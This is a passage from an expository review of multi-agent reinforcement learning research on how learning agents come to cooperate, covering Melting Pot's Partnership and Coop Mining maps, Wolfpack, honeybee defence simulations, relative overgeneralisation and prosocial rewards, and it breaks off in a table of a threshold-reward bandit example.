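The Melting Pot suites test how trained agents perform alongside agents they did not encounter in training. Researchers may train a population on a map for as long as they like. They then place some of its members, the focal agents, on the same map with other agents, called the background population. The score is the average reward of the focal agents, which do not learn during the test. The focal agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others.

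For Partnership, this design requires background agents that can guard a door and harvest with restraint. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports that, in preliminary work, it was quite difficult to get the best available agents to learn this. The designers therefore laid invisible tiles down the middle of each room during training, and an agent lost reward whenever it crossed them. The agents learned to treat the tiles like a wall. Each guarded the entrance on its own side, ate only the apples on that side and harvested sustainably, much as agents do in Closed.

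The penalty worked by removing what makes Partnership hard. An agent that won't cross the middle doesn't share its apples with a partner, so it gets the full benefit of its own restraint. An outsider at the far door also poses little threat, as long as it avoids the middle too. In effect, the penalty reduced the coordination requirement from two agents to one during training. The resulting agents make good partners at test time, when the penalty no longer applies, but they never had to learn to depend on each other. The 2021 paper similarly notes that these agents would not truly understand trust in a general way.

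The method suggests that dividing the apples would help learners in such a room, because it gave each agent a reason both to conserve its share and to guard the nearest door. But the penalty dealt with both problems at once, so we can't tell whether learners had been held back by failing to conserve the apples or by failing to guard the doors.

### What trained agents did with two doors

The 2021 suite provides the most informative scores. They come from populations trained with three learning algorithms, once with each agent learning from its own reward and once with "prosocial" agents, which learn from the group's average reward. The table gives the average reward per agent when each population played among its own members. The ranges cover the three algorithms.

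| Version | Agents learning from own reward | Prosocial agents | Agents acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | about 16 | 51 to 66 | 30 |
| Closed | 51 to 99 | 17 to 28 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 19 to 21 | 20 to 45 | 0.2 |

On the open map, agents that learned from their own reward ate about half as much as agents moving at random. This fits the collapse that Perolat and colleagues saw, in which skilled harvesters destroyed the supply. Rooms with one door raised the learning agents' rewards to at least three times the open-map level. Adding a second door removed nearly all of that gain.

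All three algorithms show the drop from Closed to Partnership, so it probably doesn't come from a quirk of one training method. The drop is the best evidence that needing a second guard harms agents that learn independently, but it doesn't separate the need for a guard from the need to share. A room with one door and two residents would separate them. If the residents still depleted their apples, sharing would be the main problem, and if they preserved them, the second door would be. The Melting Pot suites don't include such a map.

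Prosocial agents did worst in Closed, the version where agents learning from their own reward did best. In Partnership, two of the three prosocial populations earned about twice as much as their counterparts. Learning from the group's reward changes an agent's reasons for guarding and for leaving apples, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the second door either.

The tests with unfamiliar agents produced some odd results. When four agents trained on their own reward joined twelve good partners, they averaged between 17 and 35 apples, depending on the algorithm. Prosocial agents in the same position got fewer than 5. When four agents trained on their own reward instead joined twelve aggressive agents that zapped often and harvested unsustainably, they averaged between 72 and 102, even though the suite's designers had described that situation as having no good options.

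One plausible explanation is that good partners are also good at keeping others out. A visitor that reaches a room after both doors are guarded will get little to eat, even if it would have cooperated inside. Aggressive agents may leave more apples for a visitor because they zap one another out of play, as in Perolat and colleagues' third phase. A low score among good partners is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't cooperate, since it may never have had the chance.

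Some agents also trained directly in each test situation, which gives a rough idea of what was achievable. Among twelve good partners, these agents averaged 44, more than any population that had trained without those partners. So agents can learn to do fairly well around reliable guards, even if groups of beginners rarely produce them. Agents trained directly among the aggressive agents reached 224.

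The 2022 suite made the test easier to interpret by starting two agents inside the room. In one scenario, a single focal agent joins six good partners. In another, two good partners visit five focal agents. Both agents that start inside are focal, so they can succeed by cooperating with a familiar partner. Other scenarios add either zappers or "pacifists", which never fire but strip any patch they reach. Pacifists are easier to keep out, so guarding is less difficult in that scenario, but the pair inside still has to harvest with restraint. Agapiou and colleagues report that prosocial agents did best in Partnership overall, as they did in Open.

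### Results since 2025

The large gap between one door and two in the 2021 results does not appear in newer figures. In a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Vargas, Kastel and colleagues compared their own agents with the 2022 suite's standard baseline. They list the baseline's average training reward as 32.8 in Closed and 31.9 in Partnership, with a spread of more than ten around each figure.

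Several differences between the suites could account for this. The newer maps have fewer than half as many agents, so each guard faces fewer intruders. Two agents start inside the Partnership room, so they don't have to fight their way in. Agapiou and colleagues also retuned their algorithms and changed how agents process rewards of different sizes. Without a run that changes only one of these, nobody can tell which mattered. The harm done by the second door may therefore depend at least as much on crowding, or on how agents get into the room, as on the number of guards.

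Vargas and colleagues' own agents trained for 1.5 million steps, compared with a billion for the baseline. They earned about 19 in Closed and 28 in Partnership. Adding a second network that monitors the first one's performance raised these figures to about 21 and 29, but the increases are within the spread of the results. The higher Partnership score doesn't show that two doors help, because agents early in training may earn a fair amount when they don't yet harvest well enough to strip the patches. Average reward also doesn't show whether any agent was guarding.

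*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts four agents on the two-door Partnership map but changes the goal. An agent that nobody has zapped gets a reward of 1 for its first apple, and loses that reward if someone zaps the agent later. Further apples are worth nothing, so no agent has a reason to conserve a patch or hold a door for a partner, and the experiment doesn't test joint defence.

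*SocialJax* (2025) offers a faster set of social-dilemma environments, some with shared resources that agents can exhaust, and compares agents that learn from individual rewards with agents that learn from common rewards. An extension, *OpenSocialJax* (2026), tests eight language models on a version of Commons Harvest with changing layouts and hidden rules. The models worked out many of the rules and often improved after their first attempt, but every team eventually exhausted the apples. These results are evidence about restraint, which Partnership also requires, but they don't show whether two agents can rely on each other to guard a resource.

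### Prey that stand together

A guard in Partnership has to stay at a particular place, but in Predator Prey: Alley Hunt, another environment in the 2022 suite, prey can defend each other wherever they are together. Prey look for apples in a maze full of dead ends, where predators can trap them. When a predator tries to eat a prey, the game counts the other prey and the predators within a radius of three squares. If the prey outnumber the predators, the attack fails. Prey that were safe from one predator may therefore need more prey nearby when a second predator arrives.

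Prey can defend each other without spending time at a guard post, but staying together leaves them with less food because they compete for the same apples. A prey that sets off alone is more likely to reach an apple first. Free-riding is difficult, because an agent has to be near the group to be protected, and being there adds it to the number of defenders. The exception is on some of the suite's other predator-prey maps, which contain acorns. An acorn is worth 18 apples but takes a long time to eat, and a prey that is eating one doesn't count towards the defence of others, though it can still benefit from theirs. Alley Hunt has only apples, so prey can't free-ride in this way.

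In the test scenarios, eight prey face five predators. Sometimes all eight prey come from the population under test, and sometimes only one does and has to cooperate with seven strangers. Agapiou and colleagues note that the prey must hold off the predators long enough to get through a narrow passage near tall grass that predators can't enter. Because the numbers of predators and prey are fixed, the scenarios can't show how behaviour changes as the defence requires more agents. They also don't isolate joint defence from the other skills a prey needs, such as navigating the maze and managing its limited stamina.

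### Honeybees and the resistance of a predator

*Collective defense of honeybee colonies* (López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues, 2020) does vary the number of defenders needed. It simulates colonies of 100 bees facing a predator that leaves only after a certain number of stings, which represents its resistance. A bee dies when it stings, so this is also the number of bees that must sting. The bees decide one after another whether to sting. Each sting releases a unit of alarm pheromone, so later bees can smell roughly how many have already stung. In the basic version, the predator also kills one bee per step until it leaves.

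If it takes 26 stings to stop the predator, the best response is for the first 26 bees to sting and the rest to hold back. The colony then loses 26 bees to stinging and 26 to the predator, leaving 48 alive. After 80,000 simulated attacks, the colonies came close to this, averaging about 47 survivors.

The task became harder when the predator's resistance varied between 16 and 40 stings, because the bees couldn't tell in advance how many stings they would need. They learned to sting readily at low levels of pheromone and less at higher levels, and they stopped once even the most resistant predator should have left. Colonies that met only weaker predators, with a resistance of 7 to 16 stings, stopped much earlier. When López-Incera and colleagues made weak predators four times as common as strong ones, the bees became less likely to sting at high pheromone levels, and they lost more of the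 colony when a strong predator came.

When many disturbances were false alarms, the first simulated bees became less likely to sting, but stinging increased more steeply once some bees had stung. Real bees show part of this pattern. In López-Incera and colleagues' laboratory tests, about 20 percent of bees stung a moving dummy that carried no alarm pheromone, and about 60 percent did when it carried seven fresh stingers. At very high concentrations of the main pheromone component, stinging declined again.

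The model is the clearest case here of learned defence adjusting to the number of defenders required, but it leaves out the conflict that Partnership was built to test. All the bees share one policy, and its reward depends on how many of the colony survive. So a bee can't learn to protect itself by leaving the stinging to others, as it surely would if its reward depended on its own survival. The pheromone also gives each bee a running count of the others that have acted, whereas a guard in the apple room has to stay at its door without knowing whether its partner is still at the other one.

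## The view that needing one another produces cooperation

An agent that can get a reward only by acting with others has a selfish reason to act with them. On this view, that reason is enough to produce cooperation. Agents don't need to value one another's rewards or punish idlers, because an agent that doesn't join the work gets nothing.

Evolutionary theorists have made a similar argument about people. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* sets out the interdependence hypothesis of the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues. It holds that human forms of cooperation emerged when early humans came to depend on foraging together, a shift that probably began around 2 million years ago. Anyone who can't eat without a partner gains from helping that partner. Under this hypothesis, individuals may want to leave the helping to others, but they are often pivotal, so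 they have an incentive to help to make sure it gets done. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* cites supporting cross-cultural studies in which people were more inclined to share food and to help others in economic games if their society depended on coordinated work.

For learning agents, the view fits the earlier calculations, in which free-riding doesn't benefit an agent if a task needs everyone or rewards only those who take part. But self-interested agents continue joint work more easily than they start it, so the view depends on random exploration giving untrained agents enough joint successes to learn from.

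### Two wolves and one prey

Wolfpack, a hunting game introduced by Leibo and colleagues, is probably the best-known experiment supporting the view. Two learning agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey, in episodes of 1,000 steps. A wolf captures the prey by touching it. Each wolf receives a reward of r_team if the other wolf is inside a diamond-shaped area around the prey; otherwise, only the captor is rewarded, with r_lone. Leibo and colleagues justify the bonus for capturing prey together by explaining that scavengers may steal a carcass from a lone wolf but have more trouble with two.

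They trained wolves with different ratios of r_team to r_lone and different capture radii, which set the size of the area around the prey, and counted the wolves inside that area at each capture. The average count rose with both the ratio and the radius. The wolves also learned two ways of hunting together. In one, they met first and then moved towards the prey as a pair. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited for its partner to arrive before capturing it.

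A wolf learning to wait must pass up a guaranteed reward. At the usual discount of 0.99 per step, a team reward twice the size of the lone reward is worth waiting up to 68 steps for, and one five times the size is worth up to 160, provided the prey doesn't escape. Leibo and colleagues found more lone captures among agents that discounted the future less, although by this reasoning those agents should wait more readily. They offered no explanation for this result in Wolfpack.

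The effect of the radius is weaker evidence than it looks, because the radius also determines which captures count as joint. Suppose two wolves chase the prey while ignoring each other, and one touches it while the other is four squares away. The game records a lone capture if the radius is three and a joint capture if it is six. Part of the increase in joint captures could therefore come from the wider radius, even if the wolves cooperate no more than before. The bonus doesn't have this problem, because changing it doesn't change how captures are counted.

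Even a real increase in joint captures may involve little teamwork. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of predators on small grids where one predator could catch prey alone. Some predators learned from their own rewards and others from the pair's combined reward. The researchers compared the trained predators with randomly moving ones in 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. On the smaller grid, the trained pair was more often close to the prey together at a capture in 20 of the 24 combinations. But the pair was less often on opposite sides of the prey in 21, and gained from hunting with each other rather than with a random partner in only two. Atif and colleagues conclude that the predators "ganged up without coordination", and note that two agents each chasing the nearest prey would produce the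 same pattern. Wolves that wait for a partner do more than this, so their waiting is better evidence of cooperation than the capture counts.

Atif and colleagues also predicted that predators would coordinate more when the prey could outrun them, but predators caught prey together least often in those conditions. This result counts against the idea that needing help is enough to produce cooperation, although a predator got the same reward for reaching prey alone as with a partner. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) found large gains from extra predators when the prey was faster. However, the predators divided the work into chasing and blocking only when they shared the reward.

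Wolfpack's incentives are also not always the same. Leibo and colleagues treated wolves trained with a large bonus and radius as cooperators and wolves trained with small ones as defectors, then paired the two kinds and estimated what each earned. Depending on the settings, the payoffs matched a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, a game in which a player does best to defect against a cooperator but both do worst if both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma cases, a self-interested wolf did better to defect.

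### Apples that one agent can gather alone

The same paper describes Gathering, a game with no joint task. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, which reappear after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from play for a set time, leaving the agent that fired alone with the apples.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or tagged rivals stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases.

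The two games also responded differently to changes in the learners themselves.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | more firing | fewer lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | less firing | fewer lone captures |
| Less discounting of future rewards | more firing | more lone captures |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Picking apples hardly depends on what the other agent does, while tagging a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than hunting as a pair, which requires a wolf to take account of its partner's position. A larger network learns the harder behaviour better, whether that is attack or cooperation. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, adds that the larger networks tagged rivals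 more often at every level of scarcity.

Wolves with small networks cooperate less than wolves with large networks under the same rewards, so incentives alone don't determine how much agents cooperate. The two games also aren't a controlled comparison, since they differ in the reward for joint action, the presence of a weapon and the kind of food. But they show that the same learning rule can produce teamwork or aggression, depending on the task.

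### Predators that form a ring

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *MAgent*, reported a similar contrast among many more agents. Their software platform, also called MAgent, can run up to a million agents at once. In its pursuit game, predators gain reward by attacking prey, and prey lose reward when attacked. After training, nearby predators formed rings that locked the prey in and collected a reward at every step. In the platform's own gathering game, agents rushed for the food at first but tried to kill each other when they came close.

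Zheng and colleagues presented these games as a demonstration, without giving capture rates or comparing the rings with what predators achieved alone or under different rewards. The agents also shared a single neural network, so whatever one predator learned was available to the others. This may matter a good deal, because predators with separate networks failed to learn to cooperate in Simple Tag, a chasing game in *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments*.

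*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same behaviour in more detail. Its prey move 1.5 times as fast as its predators. Four predators learned to surround a prey in the open, and groups of two or three did so elsewhere, presumably with obstacles blocking the remaining sides. Training used 20 predators and 40 prey, and tests used up to 180 predators and 360 prey. However, the predators received a specific reward for surrounding prey, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have learned to do this just from needing to catch prey.

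### What made joint hunting learnable

The argument from self-interest depends on only some of the features that make Wolfpack and pursuit favourable cases. One feature it depends on is that the reward goes only to those who take part. A wolf on the far side of the map gets nothing from a capture, so it has a reason to come closer. If every wolf received the team reward wherever it was, a wolf could leave the hunt to its partner, unless the task needed both of them.

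In its strict form, the argument also assumes that agents can't earn a reward alone. This isn't true in Wolfpack, where the coordination requirement is one because a lone wolf can make a capture. A second wolf only increases the reward. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that agents learn to act together when doing so earns them sufficiently more reward than acting alone.

The reward for catching prey alone probably helped the wolves learn to cooperate. A wolf that hasn't learned to cooperate can still learn to chase prey, and two wolves chasing the same prey will sometimes be near it together and get the larger reward. This wouldn't happen if hunting alone meant chasing different prey, as in a stag hunt, where time spent on hares is time away from the stag.

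The argument from self-interest doesn't depend on a graded reward of this kind. If a capture required two wolves and a lone wolf got nothing, each would have an even stronger reason to cooperate. But the wolves would get no reward until they happened to succeed together, so they would have much less to learn from. The frequent rewards in pursuit also help agents learn but aren't part of the argument. A predator there earns something from its first attack, before a ring is complete.

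In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three agents on an eight-by-eight grid had to gather food by loading it at the same moment, with enough combined strength for the item. After 100,000 episodes, they succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. With an added shaping reward, an extra signal that guides learning towards the goal, they succeeded in more than 94 percent of episodes. The agents needed one another just as much in both versions, so need can't explain the difference.

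*Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports an even lower success rate. Three agents try to reach the exits of maps with coloured lasers, and each map comes with a proof that they can't all get out without helping one another. Across five learning algorithms and all stages of training, all three escaped in 332 of 15.75 million episodes, or about one in 47,000. At the end of training, a single agent got out in 20 to 34 percent of test episodes, depending on the set of maps, but agents cooperated in any way in at most 3.4 percent. *Laser Learning Environment* (2024), which describes a world of this type, identifies a likely reason. Blocking a laser so that others can pass earns no reward, although the team can't make progress without it.

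These failures show that a learner can need its partners and never discover that it does. Mutual need should therefore lead to cooperation through trial and error only if agents receive some reward before they have learned to cooperate. The failures are still consistent with the argument about incentives, because an agent that knew how its partners would behave might well choose to help.

### Raising the number of agents required

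A direct test of the view would change only the coordination requirement. *Stateful active facilitator* (2022) introduced HECOGrid, a set of gridworlds that allow this. Researchers can set how many agents it takes to pick up a treasure without changing the number of agents, treasures or obstacles. Atif and colleagues also built a version of their game that requires two predators for each capture, but did not run it.

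*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent test of this view. In its survival game, ALEM, teams of three agents mine, build, craft and fight. By default, only the agents that take part in a joint task get its bonus. Some tasks give no reward without joint action, while others give a small reward to an agent working alone and a larger one to a group. A single setting raises the chance that a joint task needs all three agents from 30 percent on Easy to 60 percent on Medium and 90 percent on Hard, while the map and the number of opportunities for joint work stay the same.

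The coordination score measures what share of the available reward for joint achievements a team collects, with each achievement counting once per episode. The table gives the scores of the best learning algorithm after two amounts of training, and of a team controlled by a hand-written program with access to the whole map and the requirements of every task.

| Setting | Learners, 100 million steps | Learners, 1 billion steps | Hand-written program |
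|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20.0% | 22.0% | 36.5% |
| Medium | 17.0% | 19.8% | 31.8% |
| Hard | 5.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

After 100 million steps, the learners did far worse on Hard than in the other two settings, although their scores for ordinary achievements were about 12 percent in all three. Training for a billion steps closed most of the gap. This gives some support to a modest version of the view, since agents with individual rewards can learn a fair amount of joint work even when it usually takes the whole team. It does not support the stronger idea that agents cooperate more when they need more partners.

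It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the number of agents, because the Hard setting also changes other things. From Easy to Hard, the time an agent has to finish what another has started falls from 9–17 steps to 3–6. Agents that attempt a role outside their speciality succeed 10 percent of the time instead of 70. Solo attempts at the tasks that allow them fail 90 percent of the time instead of 30, which ought to make working together more attractive. The score of the hand-written program, which does not learn or respond to incentives, fell by more than half, so much of the added difficulty must lie in carrying out the tasks.

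One result with language models fits the view. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), agents contributed to a public good one after another and gave more when the required total was higher. But because the requirement was on the total, one generous agent could in principle make up for another that gave little. *CooperBench* (2026) varied the number of language-model agents working together on 46 coding tasks, and success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. A single agent could attempt the same work, so the decline reflects the difficulty of coordinating a larger group rather than a greater need for partners.

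## The view that learners settle for what they can do alone

Many environments with a joint task also offer a task an agent can do alone, usually for a smaller reward. According to the second view, independent learners end up doing the solo task even when the joint one pays far more. They try the joint task early in training, when their partners are still acting at random, and it usually fails. They give it up before their partners have had time to learn it. This keeps the start-up problem going, because each agent that gives up makes the joint task less rewarding for the others.

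### How learning abandons the joint task

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between a joint task and a solo task. The solo task always pays 1. The joint task pays each agent 5 if both choose it, but an agent that tries it alone loses 5. If the partner chooses the joint task with probability q, an agent that chooses it earns on average

5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5

This is more than 1 only if q is above 0.6.

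Suppose also that each agent explores some of the time by choosing an action at random, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. A random choice is the joint task half the time. The table gives the average reward for choosing the joint task, depending on how often the partner explores and what it does otherwise.

| Share of partner's actions that are random | Partner otherwise works alone | Partner otherwise chooses the joint task | Solo task, for comparison |
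|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10% | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Training usually starts in the top row and moves down as exploration falls. In the top row, the joint task averages 0 and the solo task 1, so both agents come to estimate a higher value for working alone. Each then chooses the joint task less often, which lowers the other's average further. By the bottom row, an attempt at the joint task loses 4.5 on average, and the few attempts the agents still make while exploring keep their estimates of it low. If both agents had started out favouring the joint task, with exploration below 80 percent, the same learning rule would have kept them favouring it.

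The problem can arise without the penalty, though the penalty makes it worse. Without it, the joint task averages 5q, which beats the solo task once q exceeds 0.2. A partner choosing at random between two options easily exceeds that. But on a map, a random partner also has to reach the right place at the right time by chance. If it does so one time in twenty, the joint task averages 0.25, well below the solo task's 1.

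Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as a preference for a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in that equilibrium does better against arbitrary actions by its partners. Claus and Boutilier studied the underlying problem in 1998 in small games with a shared reward, and Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat covered it in a 2012 survey of how independent learners fail to coordinate. Agents with a shared reward have no conflict of interest, so selfishness can't fully explain the problem. When an agent has two options and a completely random partner, the comparison it makes between them is the same one that defines risk dominance, so learning starts out favouring the risk-dominant equilibrium.

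The problem isn't specific to Q-learning either. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found it both in methods that estimate the value of actions and in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* explains that policy-gradient methods search close to the agents' current behaviour. In the example, if both agents mostly work alone, an agent that attempts the joint task slightly more often gets less reward, so the method moves it back towards working alone.

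One remedy is to make agents give less weight to failures, since many failures come from the partner's exploration. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) describes earlier "lenient" methods that do this. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each agent samples several situations that might follow its action and learns from the one with the highest estimated value. An agent in the example that remembered only the best result of each task would value the joint task at 5 after a single success. This optimism backfires when failures have another cause. If the partner never takes part, or the joint task succeeds only by rare luck, an optimistic agent may keep losing 5 at each attempt.

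Shi and Liu instead train agents with altered rewards first, then transfer what the agents have learned to the original task. Removing the penalty from the example would raise the joint task's average reward with a random partner from 0 to 2.5, enough for both agents to learn it. The designer could then restore the penalty, because agents that both choose the joint task rarely incur it. Shi and Liu report that their method overcame severe relative overgeneralisation in several cooperative tasks. But removing a penalty doesn't make agents that act at random succeed together more often. When Agapiou and colleagues trained agents on cooking games without the usual extra rewards for intermediate steps, the agents scored close to random, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of exploring jointly.

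Gifting, which lets an agent give some of its reward to another, could also solve the example. Suppose one agent pays its partner 2 for each attempt at the joint task. Even if the payer chooses at random, the partner now averages 2 from the joint task, so it learns to choose that task. The payer can then earn 5 from the joint task, or 3 after the gift. Once both agents reliably choose the joint task, the gifts can stop. Getting a selfish learner to start giving is difficult because a gift lowers its reward immediately, while the benefit comes only after the partner has learned, perhaps many episodes later, and an independent learner's estimates don't connect the gift to that benefit.

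### When an agent also values its partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, changed what the agents learn from. Their prosocial agents learn from the average of their own reward and their partner's. In the simplest game, hunting together pays each agent 2, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone pays an amount g, which may be negative. A selfish agent does better to hunt if its partner hunts with probability above

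(1 − g) / (2 − g)

For a prosocial agent, the same calculation gives exactly half this figure. If an agent loses 1 by hunting alone, a selfish agent needs its partner to hunt 67 percent of the time, while a prosocial agent needs only 33 percent. The prosocial figure is lower because an agent that stays away while its partner hunts earns 1 but also counts the partner's loss from hunting alone.

However large the penalty, a prosocial agent needs less than a 50 percent chance that its partner will hunt for hunting to be the better choice, so it should hunt even with a partner that acts at random. Once it hunts reliably, a selfish partner earns more by hunting too. One prosocial agent can therefore be enough for both to hunt, and it may earn more itself than if it had been selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in two-player stag hunts, making either agent prosocial enough leaves joint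 hunting as the only stable outcome that agents can reach from uncertain starting expectations. In their simulations of the simple game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although some pairs still failed.

They then trained pairs of agents on three games played on a five-by-five grid.

| Game | Safe behaviour | Joint behaviour | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | collect plants worth 1 | step on the stag together, for 5 each | an agent that meets the stag alone loses points |
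| Harvest | pick young plants, for 1 | wait for plants to mature, when picking one gives both agents 2 | the partner may pick the plant while it is young |
| Escalation | stop early | keep stepping together onto marked squares, for 1 each per step | if one agent stops, the other loses more the longer the run has lasted |

Raising the risk made agents coordinate less, and making both agents prosocial generally helped them coordinate. The same pattern appeared in a version of the video game Pong that rewarded both players for keeping the ball in play. Making both agents prosocial helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest when the risk was extremely high.

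A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and if one agent learns to wait, the other can easily learn to do the same. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent, so during early exploration an agent usually meets it alone. Even a prosocial agent then learns to keep away. If both agents are prosocial, each has a reason to join the hunt to spare its partner the loss from meeting the stag alone. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it. Prosocial reward can make a joint catch more valuable, but the agents so rarely stepped on the stag at the same moment that they had little chance to learn this.

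Making a single agent prosocial also works less well in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the simple stag hunt with their neighbours on a network, using the same action with each neighbour. When four agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence, probably because each selfish agent now had three other partners. If those three act at random, one partner who always hunts raises the average hunting rate among an agent's partners from 50 to 62.5 percent. With a payoff of −1 for hunting alone, that rate must reach 67 percent before hunting is worthwhile.

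The worst results came from a game in which each of five agents chose an effort from 0 to 5. Each agent received a reward proportional to the lowest effort in the group, minus a penalty for its own effort. High effort is therefore worthwhile only if everyone makes it, as in a task where M = N. If an agent's four partners choose at random, the chance that all of them choose at least 3 is one in sixteen. The agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all five were prosocial and the benefit was large.

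Prosocial reward also has drawbacks. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner can exploit a prosocial agent in games that aren't stag hunts, and that an agent does better by being selfish if its partner won't adapt. The partner's reward may also slow learning by adding noise when the agent has little effect on it. In Agapiou and colleagues' tests, prosocial agents did best in a stag-hunt environment but worse than self-interested agents on average across the suite.

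In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir and colleagues (2024) varied the environment instead of the agents' rewards. They built a gridworld stag hunt that closely matched the choice in the one-shot game. As they made the gridworld more complex, the agents converged on worse strategies that matched the risk-dominant equilibrium. This fits the idea that agents abandon joint tasks that are hard to complete by chance, although a complex environment can also make other parts of the task harder to learn.

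### Mining gold and catching stags

Coop Mining does not penalize a failed attempt at gold, but the miner could have spent that time on iron. The reward is 8 for each of the two miners who extract gold and 1 for iron, so if an attempt at gold takes as long as mining iron, it is worthwhile when it succeeds more than one time in eight. The gold flashes after the first strike to show that a second miner has three steps to join in.

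An untrained partner could make gold worthwhile if it were already facing the lump. Choosing at random among eight actions, it would use its mining beam at least once in those three steps about 33 percent of the time. But it would have to be in position for roughly 38 percent of attempts to raise the overall success rate to one in eight, which is unlikely on a large map, where partners are usually out of sight. Adding miners makes it more likely that someone is close enough to help, but also that a third joins in and spoils the attempt. *CoDreamer* (2024), which uses a version with four agents, suggests that they could earn more by telling each other where ore is and when they intend to mine it.

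Mining iron can be the best response to the other miners rather than a failure to cooperate. In one of Agapiou and colleagues' test scenarios, the agent under test joins miners that were trained to extract only iron, so any time it spends on gold is wasted. In another, the other miners extract only gold, and the agent does best by finding one and helping it. A third scenario has four iron miners and one gold miner. The agent can identify the gold miner by its failed attempts to mine gold, then follow it from lump to lump. An agent that always mines iron would miss this opportunity.

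Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested a two-player version with cross-play, which pairs a trained agent with partners it did not train with. Their agent estimates its partner's position when the partner is out of sight, and predicts what the partner will do next. They trained it on a 16-by-16 map and tested it on the full 27-by-27 map with cooperators, defectors and a mixed type of partner. It averaged 213.5, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two earlier methods.

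Tracking an unseen partner should help an agent meet it at the gold. But we can't tell from average reward alone how often this happened, since an agent could earn 200 from 25 lumps of gold or 200 of iron. Yang and colleagues' general set-up also gives both players a shared reward, so the result is better evidence about how agents coordinate with strangers than about what self-interested miners learn.

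In 2020, Böhmer and colleagues introduced a predator game that adds a direct penalty. One predator can catch a hare, but at least two must be next to a stag and use their catch action at the same time to catch it. If too few do so, the whole team loses reward (the miscapture penalty). Predators that make a catch take no further part in the episode, so one that catches a hare can no longer hunt a stag or help others catch one. The penalty can discourage stag hunting even though all the agents share the reward and so have the same interests.

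McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used this game to study ad hoc teamwork, in which agents have to work with unfamiliar teammates without planning together first. They compared two critics. A critic is a network that predicts future reward during training so that the learner can judge whether an action did better than expected. The first critic received only the histories of the agents in training, while the second also received their teammates' histories. Neither gave the agents extra information at test time. With one of the learning algorithms, agents trained with the second critic earned more on average with all four types of teammate, and the difference was statistically significant for three.

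McAlinden and colleagues explain the advantage with a game in which two learners and four teammates receive a reward only if all six choose the same option. All four teammates choose the first option 66 percent of the time if each chooses it 90 percent of the time, but only 0.4 percent of the time if each chooses it 25 percent of the time. A critic that receives the teammates' past choices as input can distinguish these types of team, so a bad team is less likely to make an action look bad. In their example, this information nearly halved the variance in the estimates of the first option's value, but it increased the variance when the learners mostly chose the second option.

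Under idealised assumptions, both critics' estimates of an action's value are the same on average. The extra information can make learning less noisy, but it doesn't remove the low average reward that causes relative overgeneralisation. The higher returns also don't show whether the agents caught more stags or just made fewer failed attempts.

### When a group is too small to learn anything

A multi-armed bandit is a simpler model of trial and error, with no map or movement. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and learns how much reward each tends to give. *Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards* (Ledford and Regli, 2025) studies a version in which an arm gives a reward only if enough agents choose it at the same time. The agents don't know how many agents each arm requires. In the basic example, three agents choose among five arms, and those that choose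 the same arm split its reward.

| Arm | Agents needed | Chance of paying with enough agents | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 12 |
| 4 (decoy) | 2 | 0% | 0 |

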